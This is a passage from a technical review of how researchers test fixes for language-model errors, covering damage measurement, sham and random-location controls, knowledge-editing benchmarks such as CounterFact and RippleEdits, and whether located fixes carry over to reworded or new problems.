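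Damage is harder to measure than repair because it is usually rarer. If a fix breaks 1 percent of correct answers, a test with 40 near neighbours has a 67 percent chance (0.99⁴⁰) of finding no damage. The researcher would need 299 neighbours for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one broken answer. Finding no damage in 40 neighbours is also compatible with a true damage rate of almost 9 percent.

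Comparing overall benchmark scores is even less sensitive. On 200 questions with 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a one-point loss would be indistinguishable from noise if the researcher used different questions before and after the fix. Using the same questions and inspecting every answer that changed removes much of this noise, but a one-point loss is still only about two questions. A finding of no significant change therefore often means that the benchmark was too small to detect one.

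### Random locations and sham edits

A high repair rate on held-out cases shows that the fix generalizes, but the researcher also needs controls to test whether the explanation accounts for why this change works and others don't.

A random-location control should use components of the same type as the proposed location and allow the same amount of tuning at each, because trained edits have improved truthfulness even at random heads. If the researcher tests 99 random locations, a proposed location that is no better than the others has a 1 in 100 chance of coming top by luck. With four random locations that chance is 1 in 5, so a few controls can't establish much on their own.

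A sham edit alters the same component as the fix, by the same amount but in a random direction. If it repairs as many failures as the fix does, almost any disturbance would have changed those wrong answers. The two edits have to be equal in size because larger changes tend to alter more answers, whatever their direction.

A sharper control uses a direction that might work for a trivial reason. For a multiple-choice bug, the researcher could copy in a component's output from an unrelated question that has the same correct letter. If this repairs the failure, the original fix may only have been giving the model the correct letter.

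### A frozen test with too few failures

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used most of these safeguards. It studied multiple-choice questions that the model Qwen3-32B answered correctly before they were reworded but incorrectly afterwards. The rewordings changed the vocabulary, changed the grammar or added irrelevant text. The fix, a form of activation patching, replaced one component's output at the last token of the reworded prompt with its output on the original wording.

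An initial test failed. It used components chosen by their average effect on all reworded questions, including the many that the model still got right. On 244 new rewordings, the patch showed no clear benefit for any of the three kinds. The model had failed on only three of the 244 before the patch, and the patch repaired none of them. The patch brought the model's internal state about 10 percent closer to its state on the original question, which shows that moving activations towards those of a correct run doesn't necessarily improve the answer.

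Hu and colleagues looked back at their earlier data and noticed that one component, the combined attention output at layer 54, had opposite effects on different questions. Patching it helped where rewording had made the model less confident in the right answer and hurt where rewording had made it more confident, so the effects largely cancelled when averaged over all questions. They wrote a new rule that selected components using only failures, froze the rule and the component, and collected rewordings of 250 questions they had not used before. They kept the negative result in the paper alongside the new test.

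Of 621 usable rewordings, 27 caused failures, and the patch repaired 13 of these (48 percent). Four sham edits, random changes of the same size to the same component, were also tried on each failure, and none of these 108 edits repaired anything.

They had decided in advance not to draw strong conclusions from any kind of rewording with fewer than 20 failing questions, and every kind had fewer than 20.

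| Kind of rewording | Failing questions | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 6 | 2 |
| Irrelevant text | 10 | 5 |
| Vocabulary | 11 | 6 |

If the failures are treated as independent, the Wilson interval for the patch's success rate is about 31 to 66 percent for all 27 failures and about 10 to 70 percent for the grammar rewordings alone. These intervals are slightly too narrow, because some of the 27 failures came from the same question. The result is good evidence that the direction of the patch matters, since 13 of 27 is very different from 0 of 108. But it gives only a rough idea of how often the patch works, and is too imprecise to determine whether it works better on some rewordings than others. The threshold of 20 was a rule of thumb, not a calculation of how many cases the test needed. If a model rarely fails, even 250 new questions will produce few failures to repair.

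A follow-up experiment tested whether the patch only carried the correct letter. With the answer options in four different orders, the model failed 37 times on reworded questions that it got right in every order without the rewording. The patch repaired 16 of the 37 failures. Patches from unrelated questions with the same correct letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random changes worked in none of 148. So the letter alone accounts for little of the effect.

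In the follow-up, failures also often depended on the order of the options. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure in at least one of the four orders, 28 did so in only one. A researcher who tested a single order would have missed most of these failures, and might have credited a fix with removing failures that reordering the options would also have removed.

An engineer couldn't deploy this patch as it stands, because it needs the model's activations on the original wording, and anyone who has that wording could use it instead.

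### Rephrasings and neighbours in fact editing

Much of this scoring comes from research on editing facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the ROME method and CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts for researchers to insert into a model. Because the facts are false, researchers can easily tell the edit's effect from what the model had already learned.

One of these edits changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. CounterFact scores it in three ways. The efficacy score measures whether the model now gives "English" a higher probability than "French" on the edited prompt. The paraphrase score measures the same thing on rephrasings of that prompt. The neighbourhood score measures whether the model still gives "French" the higher probability for other native French speakers, such as Montesquieu. The overall score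 is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

These are the published results for the model GPT-J, in percent:

| | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

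The three editing methods look equally good on efficacy alone. Plain fine-tuning carried over to rephrasings but also made the model prefer the new answer for almost 90 percent of the neighbours. Limited fine-tuning preserved the answers for neighbours but often failed on rephrasings. ROME's neighbourhood score of 78.9 should be compared with the unedited model's score, which is about four points higher, rather than with 100.

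An older test, zsRE, did not detect this damage because it used unrelated facts instead of neighbours. On GPT-2 XL, every editing method scored between 23.2 and 24.9 percent on zsRE's unrelated facts, against 24.2 for the unedited model. On CounterFact's neighbours, plain fine-tuning of the same model cut the score from 78.1 to 40.4.

CounterFact's scores record which of two answers is more likely, not how far the edit moved the model. Hase and colleagues therefore used versions that take the starting point into account. Their rewrite score is:

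(new answer's probability after the edit − its probability before) ÷ (1 − its probability before)

This is the improvement as a fraction of the largest possible improvement, the same idea as the net repair rate applied to probabilities.

Neighbour prompts can also be too easy a test. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) put a statement of the edited fact before each one, so the question about Montesquieu came right after a statement that Darrieux's mother tongue was English. ROME's neighbourhood score on GPT-J fell from 0.79 to 0.33. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, so the harder prompts account for part of the drop. The score for fine-tuning with limited weight changes fell only to 0.54, which was higher than ROME's.

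Editing one fact in a model should also change its answers about facts that depend on it. If a model is edited to say that Prince has a new sibling, it should also update its answer about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests edits on six criteria. Four test whether a change spreads to logical consequences, to other names for the same subject, and to two kinds of question that combine the edited fact with another one. The other two test whether the edit leaves the subject's other properties unchanged, and whether adding an item to a list preserves the existing items.

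The editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent accuracy. Edits carried over to other names for the subject with at least 86.8 percent accuracy, but they often failed on logical consequences. GPT-J edited with ROME got 53.8 percent of these consequences right for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects. In at least 68 percent of a sample of failures, the model gave a new wrong answer or stopped answering, so the edit had changed its behavior without correcting it. In the rest, the model kept its old answer.

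Testing whether an edit spreads to related facts is a good template for testing whether a fix corrects related errors. But anyone can list the related facts without knowing how the model works, because they follow from the meaning of the edit, whereas related errors follow from a mechanism that may connect logically unrelated questions.

### Re-evaluations since 2025

The near-perfect efficacy scores fell sharply under more realistic testing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took ordinary trivia questions that a model had answered wrongly and used six editing methods to insert the right answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the edited model then answered 38.5 percent of them correctly on average, whereas such methods scored about 96 percent under commonly used scoring rules.

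They traced the gap to four habits of scoring:

- Researchers tested the edit with exactly the prompt they had used to make it. Adding a short task instruction cut the score of one method, GRACE, from 99.8 to 41.2 percent on Llama-3-8B.
- They used teacher forcing, which means supplying the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts each later word. The model can't go off course after a mistake because the scorer keeps correcting it.
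- They cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. With this cut, ROME scored 95.4 percent on Llama-3-8B. When the model decided for itself where to stop, it scored 47.8.
- They gave partial credit for answers that shared some words with the correct one.

Teacher forcing and the early cut-off inflated the scores most. Some answers that failed without the cut-off began correctly, then repeated themselves endlessly or added something false. This is arguably less bad than a wrong answer, so the 38.5 percent success rate may understate how often the edit inserted the fact. It is still the better measure of a repair, because users see the whole output.

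In these experiments, single edits did little damage to unrelated answers, but most methods almost ruined the model after 1,000 edits in a row. Average accuracy on unrelated questions was 21.3 percent, and all methods but one averaged 9.3 percent on the edited questions. A fix that passes a damage test alone may therefore still do damage when engineers combine it with others. A fix can also pass a damage test because it changes almost nothing. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer through all 1,000 edits but corrected only about 2 percent of the errors.

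*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added negated prompts, a kind of neighbour that earlier tests lacked. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Using a CounterFact-based dataset, Liu, Xu and colleagues applied 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of nine methods. The edited models gave the new answer to 96 to 98 percent of the ordinary prompts, but also to 67 to 77 percent of the negated ones. They conclude that the edits link a name to an answer largely regardless of the words in between.

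The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. On one of their four datasets, the same edited models gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 percent of negated prompts. The score also doesn't subtract cases where an unedited model might well give the same answer, as with "is not English", which was true of Darrieux before the edit. Their other test avoids this problem because the model is asked whether the new fact is true or false. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with a method called MEMIT, success fell from 93.4 percent on the original prompts to 37.3 percent on this test, which is worse than guessing.

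Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that changing the metric or the number of edits per batch can change the ranking of editing methods. They also manually checked a popular scoring method that searches the output for the expected answer, and found that it tends to accept wrong outputs.

Other re-evaluations concern the denominators of the two rates. A repair rate makes sense only if the model was wrong before the fix, and *Beyond Memorization* (2025) cites a finding that earlier benchmarks had not strictly confirmed this. A damage rate likewise requires answers that were right before the fix. Liu, Xu and colleagues, who ran the negation tests, checked this in a later paper, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026). They gave an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of the zsRE questions that researchers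 use to detect damage. Its answers agreed with the dataset's on only about 33 percent of them, so the other two thirds had no correct answer for an edit to break.

The usual metric hid this because it uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the earlier tokens of the expected answer as it predicts each next one. Once the scorer has supplied "Massachusetts", for instance, a model can predict "Institute of Technology" without knowing the answer. Under this metric, the unedited model matched 40.6 percent of answer tokens on questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6 percent where it didn't. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the edited model with the unedited one and ignoring the dataset's answers. *SUIT* (2025) had already done something similar. For CounterFact it keeps only facts that the unedited model states correctly, and for zsRE it uses the model's earlier response as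 the reference.

Filtering cases creates a different problem if the fix determines which ones remain. RippleEdits scores an edit's consequences only when the edit has worked, so methods with different success rates are scored on different questions. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed this check depending on the model and method, and the paper warns against comparing the resulting scores without allowing for the selection. Otherwise, a method that succeeds only on easy edits could score higher. For bug fixes, it is safer to select cases using the unedited model alone and keep failed repairs in the count.

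### What damage reveals about a component

Collateral damage from a fix is evidence about the explanation. The explanation of the invented bug implies that the correct answers at risk are those where the best-known city is correct and little besides the famous-city head supports it. If turning the head down too far makes the model complete "The largest city in Australia is" incorrectly, the damage supports the explanation. If the model also starts to get questions about the names of rivers wrong, the head does something that the explanation leaves out.

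Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should check whether a sham edit of equal size breaks the same answers. Any sufficiently large change can push a component's output outside its normal range and disrupt later computation, so answers that the sham edit also breaks are little evidence about the component's role. If only the real fix breaks the answers, and those answers have something in common, the component probably has a second function.

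Hu and colleagues tested patches on questions after changing the order of the answer options. In one case, the correct answer moved from D to B, and the model correctly chose B. When they applied a patch recorded with the original order, the model went back to D. The patched component had evidently carried the old answer's letter as well as anything it encoded about the question's content. This happened in one of 13 checks, which gives an interval of about 1 to 33 percent for its frequency. The 13 checks appeared 39 times in the records because three parts of the experiment reused them, and counting all 39 would have overstated the result's precision.

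A larger test supported the same conclusion. The model chose the old letter in 400 of 1,614 cases when the component's output was replaced with its value from a different option order, compared with 8 cases without the replacement. But these changes were typically about five times as large as the ordinary patch, so their size may account for some of the effect.

Damage can also show that an edit does something its designers didn't intend. After Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used the ROME editing method to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model, mentioning the Louvre led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit had made the word "Louvre" promote "Rome" even in text about something else. This damage counts against the edit more than against the claim about where the model stores the fact.

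Neighbours chosen with the explanation in mind are unlikely to expose a role that the explanation omits. The researcher should therefore also compare the model before and after the fix on a broad sample of ordinary text. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues offer a suitable measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

sum over all tokens of P × log(P ÷ P*)

P is a token's probability before the edit and P* is its probability after. The sum is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows as the two sets of predictions diverge, so it can detect a change even when the most likely answer stays the same. It doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, but researchers can use it to find prompts where the fix had an effect that nobody predicted.

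## Do fixes carry over to new instances and rephrasings?

*RESCUE* provides the most direct comparison between original and rephrased problems, since it tested the same fixes on both. It studied errors that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For each model, the researchers picked five kinds of problem that it often got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another language model, then wrote 100 variants of each kind, keeping the sequence of calculations but changing the names, numbers and setting. Before any fixes, the models answered between 0 and 36 percent of the variants in each set correctly.

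### Searching for rows to switch off

The fix switches off small parts of the model's MLP blocks. Each block contains three matrices, and each row of a matrix produces one number. Both models have about a million of these rows. The search leaves the weights alone and learns only which rows to switch off, in three stages:

1. Gemini corrects the model's wrong solutions, changing as little as possible. Training then looks for rows whose removal makes the corrected solutions more likely, while keeping the model's solutions to other problems, which it already got right, about as likely as before. A limit on the number of rows per matrix keeps the set small.
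2. The model may still go wrong when it writes a solution by itself. With the chosen rows off, it therefore writes four solutions to each problem. The researchers score each one on its final answer and, using another language model as a judge, on its reasoning. Training then adjusts the choice of rows to make the better solutions more likely.
3. The search switches rows back on in groups, starting with the most weakly selected, and leaves them on if accuracy holds up.

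The final sets for the ten kinds of problem each contain 0.26 to 0.74 percent of the rows, or roughly 2,700 to 7,800 rows. *RESCUE* calls such a set an error circuit.

### The same rows on reworded problems

Gemini also rewrote all 100 problems in each set. It kept the names, numbers, method and answer, but changed the sentence structure and the order in which the story is told. The researchers then switched off the rows they had found using the original wording, without searching again.

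For Qwen's "Misleading Premise" problems, this raised accuracy from 2 to 93 percent on the original wording and from 28 to 42 percent on the new wording. The net repair rates, which divide each gain by the share wrong before the fix, are:

original: (93 − 2) ÷ 98 = 93%

rephrased: (42 − 28) ÷ 72 = 19%

For Llama's "Percentage Risk" problems, almost the whole repair survived:

original: (95 − 6) ÷ 94 = 95%

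rephrased: (92 − 26) ÷ 74 = 89%

| Model | Kind of problem | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, rephrased | Net repair rate, original | Net repair rate, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Misleading Premise | 2 → 93 | 28 → 42 | 93% | 19% |
| Qwen | Dynamic State Tracking | 1 → 91 | 17 → 25 | 91% | 10% |
| Qwen | Dropped-lowest Average | 4 → 94 | 3 → 16 | 94% | 13% |
| Qwen | Declining Group | 2 → 76 | 1 → 18 | 76% | 17% |
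| Qwen | Multiplicative Increment | 0 → 91 | 0 → 23 | 91% | 23% |
| Llama | Cumulative Target Gap | 1 → 95 | 25 → 60 | 95% | 47% |
| Llama | Scale Conversion | 36 → 92 | 35 → 53 | 88% | 28% |
| Llama | Percentage Risk | 6 → 95 | 26 → 92 | 95% | 89% |
| Llama | Unit Price | 31 → 95 | 42 → 94 | 93% | 90% |
| Llama | Fees and Change | 24 → 94 | 15 → 75 | 92% | 71% |

With the new wording, the average gain fell from 87.2 to 15.0 percentage points for Qwen and from 74.6 to 46.2 for Llama. Every fix still helped somewhat, so none depended entirely on the original phrasing. But the Qwen fixes left most of the errors uncorrected, and the paper does not explain why the fix for unit prices carried over so much better than the one for scale conversion.

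Rewording alone also repaired some errors. Qwen went from 2 to 28 percent on the Misleading Premise problems before anyone switched off a row. This isn't surprising, since the researchers had built the set around a failure in one particular wording. Rewording can also break correct answers. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed only the names or the number format in 677 GSM8K problems, for example by writing "60%" as "60 percent". Depending on the model, between 28.8 and 45.1 percent of the answers went from right to wrong. A fix tested on rephrasings therefore needs a new baseline. *RESCUE* reports one, but it doesn't report repaired and broken answers separately, so the 14-point gain on Misleading Premise could mean 14 repaired and none broken, or as many as 42 repaired and 28 broken.

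### Which problems the scores include

The scores on the original wording probably overstate how well the fixes work on new instances. The researchers divided each set of 100 problems into 80 for building the fix and 20 for testing it, but the accuracies in the table are "full-set" scores, which cover all 100. (A score of 93 percent isn't possible on 20 problems.) The fix for Misleading Premise left seven problems wrong, so its accuracy on new instances was between 65 percent, if all seven were among the 20 test problems, and 100 percent, if none were. The Declining Group fix left 24 wrong, so its accuracy on new instances could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

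The rephrased scores have a milder form of the same problem. Eighty of the 100 rephrased problems reword problems used in the search and keep the same numbers and answers, so they test new wording but not new content. The other 20 reword test problems and would test both at once, but the paper doesn't report their scores separately.

When the researchers repeated the whole search on rephrased versions of two kinds of problem per model, accuracy rose to between 94 and 96 percent. On Dynamic State Tracking, for example, switching off the old rows had given 25 percent accuracy, and switching off the new ones gave 95. So switching off rows could also fix errors on the rephrased problems, but this required different rows, or at least additional ones.

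The model may make the same mistake through different components when the wording changes. Or the mistake may have a common cause that the search misses because other rows are enough to correct whichever wording it is trained on. Comparing the old and new rows would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report how many rows are in both sets.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that rewording brings in largely different components. It traced the circuits that two models use to rate texts, before and after rewording the instructions. In one comparison, the circuits for the two wordings shared 74.9 percent of the connections found in either. Circuits traced from two halves of the same data shared only 65 to 70 percent, so rewording the instructions changed the circuit no more than using different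 examples did. However, these circuits are for ordinary rating, and a bug that appears only in certain wordings could behave differently.

### New questions from public benchmarks

A further experiment in *RESCUE* gives better evidence on new problems. The researchers collected a mixture of failures, rather than one kind of error, from GSM8K and, separately, from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They ran the same search and fine-tuned only the rows it found. They then tested the models on public benchmark questions not used in the repair.

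| Model and subject | Accuracy on the collected failures | Net repair rate | Accuracy on public questions | Net repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 0 → 53.5 | 54% | 80 → 91 | 55% |
| Llama, mathematics | 6 → 75.5 | 74% | 73 → 77 | 15% |
| Qwen, medicine | 3 → 78.5 | 78% | 59 → 60 | 2% |
| Llama, medicine | 0 → 81 | 81% | 59 → 59 | 0% |

In medicine, the fixes repaired about four fifths of the failures collected for the repair but almost none of the errors on new questions. Medical questions often depend on unrelated facts, so there may have been no shared cause to repair. The fine-tuning may have just taught the models some of the missing answers. If so, "error circuit" would be a misleading name for the rows. Qwen's mathematics result is much more impressive, because the net repair rate was as high on new questions as on the collected failures.

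Even there, most of the gain didn't require finding any rows. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the same failures with LoRA, a standard technique that trains small matrices added to the model's weights. This brought Qwen to 88 percent on GSM8K, three points below the located fix, but cut Llama's accuracy from 73 to 50 percent. The LoRA settings were probably unsuitable for Llama, since training made it so much worse at the target task, so the located fix's advantage there is weak evidence of the value of localization. In medicine, LoRA brought Qwen to 60 percent, the same as the located fix, and Llama to 57 percent.

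The located fixes did do less damage elsewhere. The table shows the average score on eight other benchmarks:

| Repair | Before | Fine-tuning located rows | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama, mathematics | 62.4 | 61.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen, medicine | 66.6 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Llama, medicine | 62.4 | 59.8 | 58.9 |

Some individual scores changed more than these averages. Llama's score on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 73 to 68 percent after the mathematics repair, and to 38 percent with LoRA. The individual scores are all whole percentages and the averages match them exactly, as they would if each benchmark had used 100 questions. If so, the difference between 91 and 88 percent on GSM8K is three questions and could easily be noise.

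The researchers also repaired the five kinds of mathematics problem one after another in the same model. After the last repair, average accuracy on the five sets was 90.8 percent for Qwen and 92.6 percent for Llama, and accuracy had not dropped by more than eight points on any set repaired earlier. But Llama's score on MATH-500, a harder mathematics benchmark, fell from 48 to 42 percent.

### Is a learned set of rows an explanation?

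At best, the rows are a minimal explanation, a list of components. *RESCUE* doesn't describe what any row responds to or what it contributes to a wrong solution. The closest it comes is counting the rows by layer. In Llama, 65.7 percent are in the later half of the layers, while in Qwen they are spread almost evenly. A list like this can't be used to predict which rewordings the fix will work on, or which other problems the model should get wrong for the same reason.

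Whether these are *the* responsible components is also uncertain. As a control, the researchers started from ten random sets of rows, each as large as the set they had found, for two kinds of problem per model. Switching off the random sets gave an average accuracy of between 0 and 13.5 percent, and never more than 30, compared with 90 to 95 percent for the rows found by the search. So it clearly isn't enough to switch off any few thousand rows. (All these scores would fit groups of 20 problems, the size of a test group, but the paper doesn't say which problems it used. If they were the test problems, 90 to 95 percent would be good evidence that the fixes work on new variants in the original style.)

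The control is hard to interpret. According to the paper, the random sets went through the same training as the real ones. If that training could swap one row for another, it is odd that it never produced a set that worked. If it couldn't, the real sets had a chance to improve that the random sets didn't. A clearer control would repeat the search with the original rows excluded. If the search then found other rows that worked just as well, the first set would be only one of several ways to correct the answers.

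The researchers didn't fine-tune any random rows either, although trained edits at random attention heads have improved truthfulness as much as edits at the proposed heads. The main searches used a single random seed, so a second run might choose different rows.

Switching off the rows for one kind of problem changed accuracy on GSM8K as a whole by no more than two points. This suggests that the rows have something to do with the particular errors, because if switching them off merely made a model more careful, it should have done better at school mathematics generally.

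### Heads that count parentheses

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) does assign roles to components in its explanation of why seven models, with up to 7 billion parameters, miscount closing parentheses in computer code. In one prompt, the comment "#print the string 454" comes before the unfinished line "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing parentheses. The models' tokenizers treat one, two, three or four closing parentheses as a single token, so a model must choose among four tokens. All seven models were nearly perfect when the answer was one or two. When it was four, the four GPT-2 models were always wrong, Llama 2 was right 1 percent of the time, and Pythia and CodeLlama were right 83 and 87 percent of the time.

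Rai and colleagues multiplied each attention head's output by the model's final matrix, ignoring all other components, to see which token the head favoured. They counted a head as sound if it favoured the correct token at least 70 percent of the time in more than one of the four tasks. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70 percent in one task, six in two tasks and one in all four. This last head was right almost every time, more often than the whole model, which averaged 96 percent. It mainly attends to the name of a function whose parenthesis is still open.

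Other components are much less selective. One CodeLlama neuron raises the scores of the three-parenthesis and four-parenthesis tokens together, so whenever it supports the right answer, it also supports a wrong one. The proposed explanation is that the models contain heads that count correctly, and errors occur when the combined output of the faulty components outweighs the output of those heads.

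The fix that follows from this, RASteer, ranks the heads by how many of the four tasks they do well, and then by a score that combines how often they promote the right token and how rarely they promote a wrong one. It multiplies the output of the top heads by a number between 1.1 and 2, which the researchers chose using separate examples. It strengthens the same heads in all four tasks because a user's prompt isn't labeled with the number of parentheses it needs.

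Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent on both the three- and four-parenthesis tasks. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100 percent on every task, except the smallest GPT-2 on four parentheses. Rai and colleagues could not find out why that model failed on that task.

### How new the test prompts were

The 150 test prompts for each task were not among the training prompts, but they differ from them only in the three-digit number, which does not affect how many parentheses the code needs. The number does sometimes affect whether a model answers correctly. Before the fix, for example, the smallest GPT-2 got 49 percent of the three-parenthesis prompts right. In most cases, though, a model was right on either none of the numbers or nearly all of them, so the test is closer to running one prompt 150 times than to testing 150 separate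 cases. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial prompts may exaggerate how well the fix works.

Prompts with different function names, or with a parenthesis opened several lines earlier, would have been a harder test. The researchers ranked the heads using examples from all four tasks, so success with four parentheses didn't test a prediction. They could also have easily tested one with the existing prompts, by choosing the heads using only one, two and three parentheses and then checking whether the same heads corrected the answers that needed four.

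The only test on more realistic code was HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, which the researchers used to look for damage. With 20 heads strengthened, the published percentages correspond to these numbers of solved problems:

| Model | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 50 | 49 |
| Llama2-7b | 19 | 28 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 17 | 18 |

A change of one problem in either direction is no evidence of an effect. Llama 2's gain of nine problems may be real, but this depends on how many solutions the fix broke. Nine new solutions and none lost would be hard to attribute to chance, but 19 new and ten lost could easily be chance. The totals also don't show whether any of the newly solved problems had previously failed because of a parenthesis. HumanEval gives reasonable evidence that the fix does not seriously harm coding, but almost no evidence that it repairs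 the bug in real programs.

More than one set of heads can also repair the error. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping groups of four heads brought accuracy to about 100 percent. This fits the explanation given here, because a model with several heads that work correctly should improve when any of them are strengthened. It also counts against the claim that the model counts parentheses in only one place.

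How the researchers chose the heads mattered in smaller models. Strengthening the top 60 heads ranked by activation patching did not help three of the four GPT-2 models with four parentheses. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening RASteer's top ten heads gave about 100 percent accuracy, but adding five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions in the prompt reduced this to 4 percent. Those five heads may well take part in counting, but they pass information to later components, and strengthening them seems to disrupt those components. The comparison between the two methods partly makes up for the lack of a control with randomly chosen heads.

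### A method that transfers and a fix that transfers

Rai and colleagues also applied RASteer to arithmetic problems with two numbers. They ranked the heads again using arithmetic examples and strengthened the top 30. Pythia's accuracy rose from 14.4 to 34.7 percent on multiplication and from 19.9 to 34.8 percent on division. Llama 3 gained at most six points on any operation, and GPT-2 XL improved only on division.

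This is evidence that the method transfers, meaning that the same procedure produces a working fix when given examples of a new problem. To show that the fix itself transfers, the researchers would still have to change the same components by the same amount and repair cases that nobody had used to choose those components. They didn't try the parentheses heads on arithmetic, and their explanation gives no reason to expect that those heads would help.

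Only a fix that transfers tests the explanation of a particular bug. A method that transfers supports a broader claim, in this case that models often make mistakes when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. Sometimes it doesn't support even that. Fine-tuning works on many kinds of errors if it has examples of each, but nobody concludes that it explains them. Similarly, the search in *RESCUE* worked on rephrased problems and medical questions when it could learn from them, but the rows it had already found often failed on rephrasings.

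Some fixes apply a fixed rule that selects a different change for each input. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026), a small language model reads the reasoning so far and picks one attention head to switch off whenever the main model is uncertain about its next token. This selector remained accurate on kinds of task absent from its training, so its rule for matching heads to situations carries over. Such a rule could be a better explanation than a fixed list of heads, but only once someone works out what rule the small model has learned.

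*Legible Failures* (2026) uses a rule that people can understand to correct a model when it confuses which of several items goes with which. The rule assumes that the model has worked out the right pairing but failed to use it. A probe reads the pairing from the model's activations, and if this differs from the model's answer, the fix pushes the activations towards the probe's reading. The researchers chose the layer using a separate set of failures, and accuracy on the test cases rose in all eight models. When the probe misread a pairing that the model had got right, the fix pushed the model away from the correct answer. The test cases were new instances from the same setup as the training cases, so they don't show whether the rule would still work if the prompts were reworded.

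### Frozen fixes on new formats and wordings

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the prompt. They studied a model that operates websites by choosing from a list of available actions. In 32.6 percent of cases it chose an action that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. They trained a probe to predict these errors and steered the model along the direction the probe had learned. This repaired 85.4 percent of the errors and broke 7.0 percent of the valid actions.

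They then presented the list of actions as numbered lines instead of in JSON. The same steering vector, at the same strength, now repaired 58.1 percent of the errors and again broke 7.0 percent of the valid actions. The percentages are consistent with 35 repairs out of 41 errors for JSON and 18 out of 31 for numbered lines, so both repair rates are imprecise, but the rate was also lower for numbered lines at the two weaker strengths they compared. The vector evidently encoded something about the format as well as the error.

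Fixes aimed at particular attention heads and MLP layers did much worse even in the original format. The best of many combinations repaired 8.9 percent of the errors. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that they can detect the error before it happens and steer the model away from it, but can't explain how the model comes to make it.

A component can also matter in most failures even when no single correction fixes them all. Han and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B by patching activations from each problem's original wording into its reworded version, one layer at a time. This corrected the answer at one or more layers in 43 of 60 failures. Steering every problem with the same average activation difference repaired only 27 of 222. Patching used activations specific to each problem and could succeed at any layer, which gave it two advantages over steering.

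*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful test of frozen fixes on new wording. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when they write long lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, listed 47 and then filled the remaining 41 places with "Volans". The researchers used eight prompts, with eight random seeds each, to look for small permanent changes to the weights that would prevent this. The edits they chose changed two neurons in E2B, three in E4B and 1,062 in the largest model, 31B. In the 26B model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks, they disabled three of these subnetworks.

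The researchers froze the edits, then tested them with new seeds on rephrasings of four of the prompts and on two new lists, the US states and the chemical elements.

| Model | Loops on the prompts used to choose the edit (of 128 runs) | Loops on the new test (of 96 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

Altogether, the edits removed 88 percent of the loops on the original prompts and 74 percent on the new test. All the loops in the new test came from the four rephrased prompts, because the models never got stuck on the two new lists. With so few prompts, the result is less certain than 384 runs per condition might suggest. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for this, the overall reduction was still clear, but they could not rule out no effect for any single model.

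The simplest edit, which reverses the output of a single neuron in E2B, removed all 13 loops on the original prompts. On the new test it removed five of the six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four. It also made the model less likely to finish its answer, with 81 of 96 runs ending naturally instead of 90. The two-neuron edit in the table removed more loops but had a similar side effect.

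In E4B, the selected edit left fewer loops than any of five edits of the same kind and size to randomly chosen neurons, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. In the 26B model, the selected edit did no better than the random edits.

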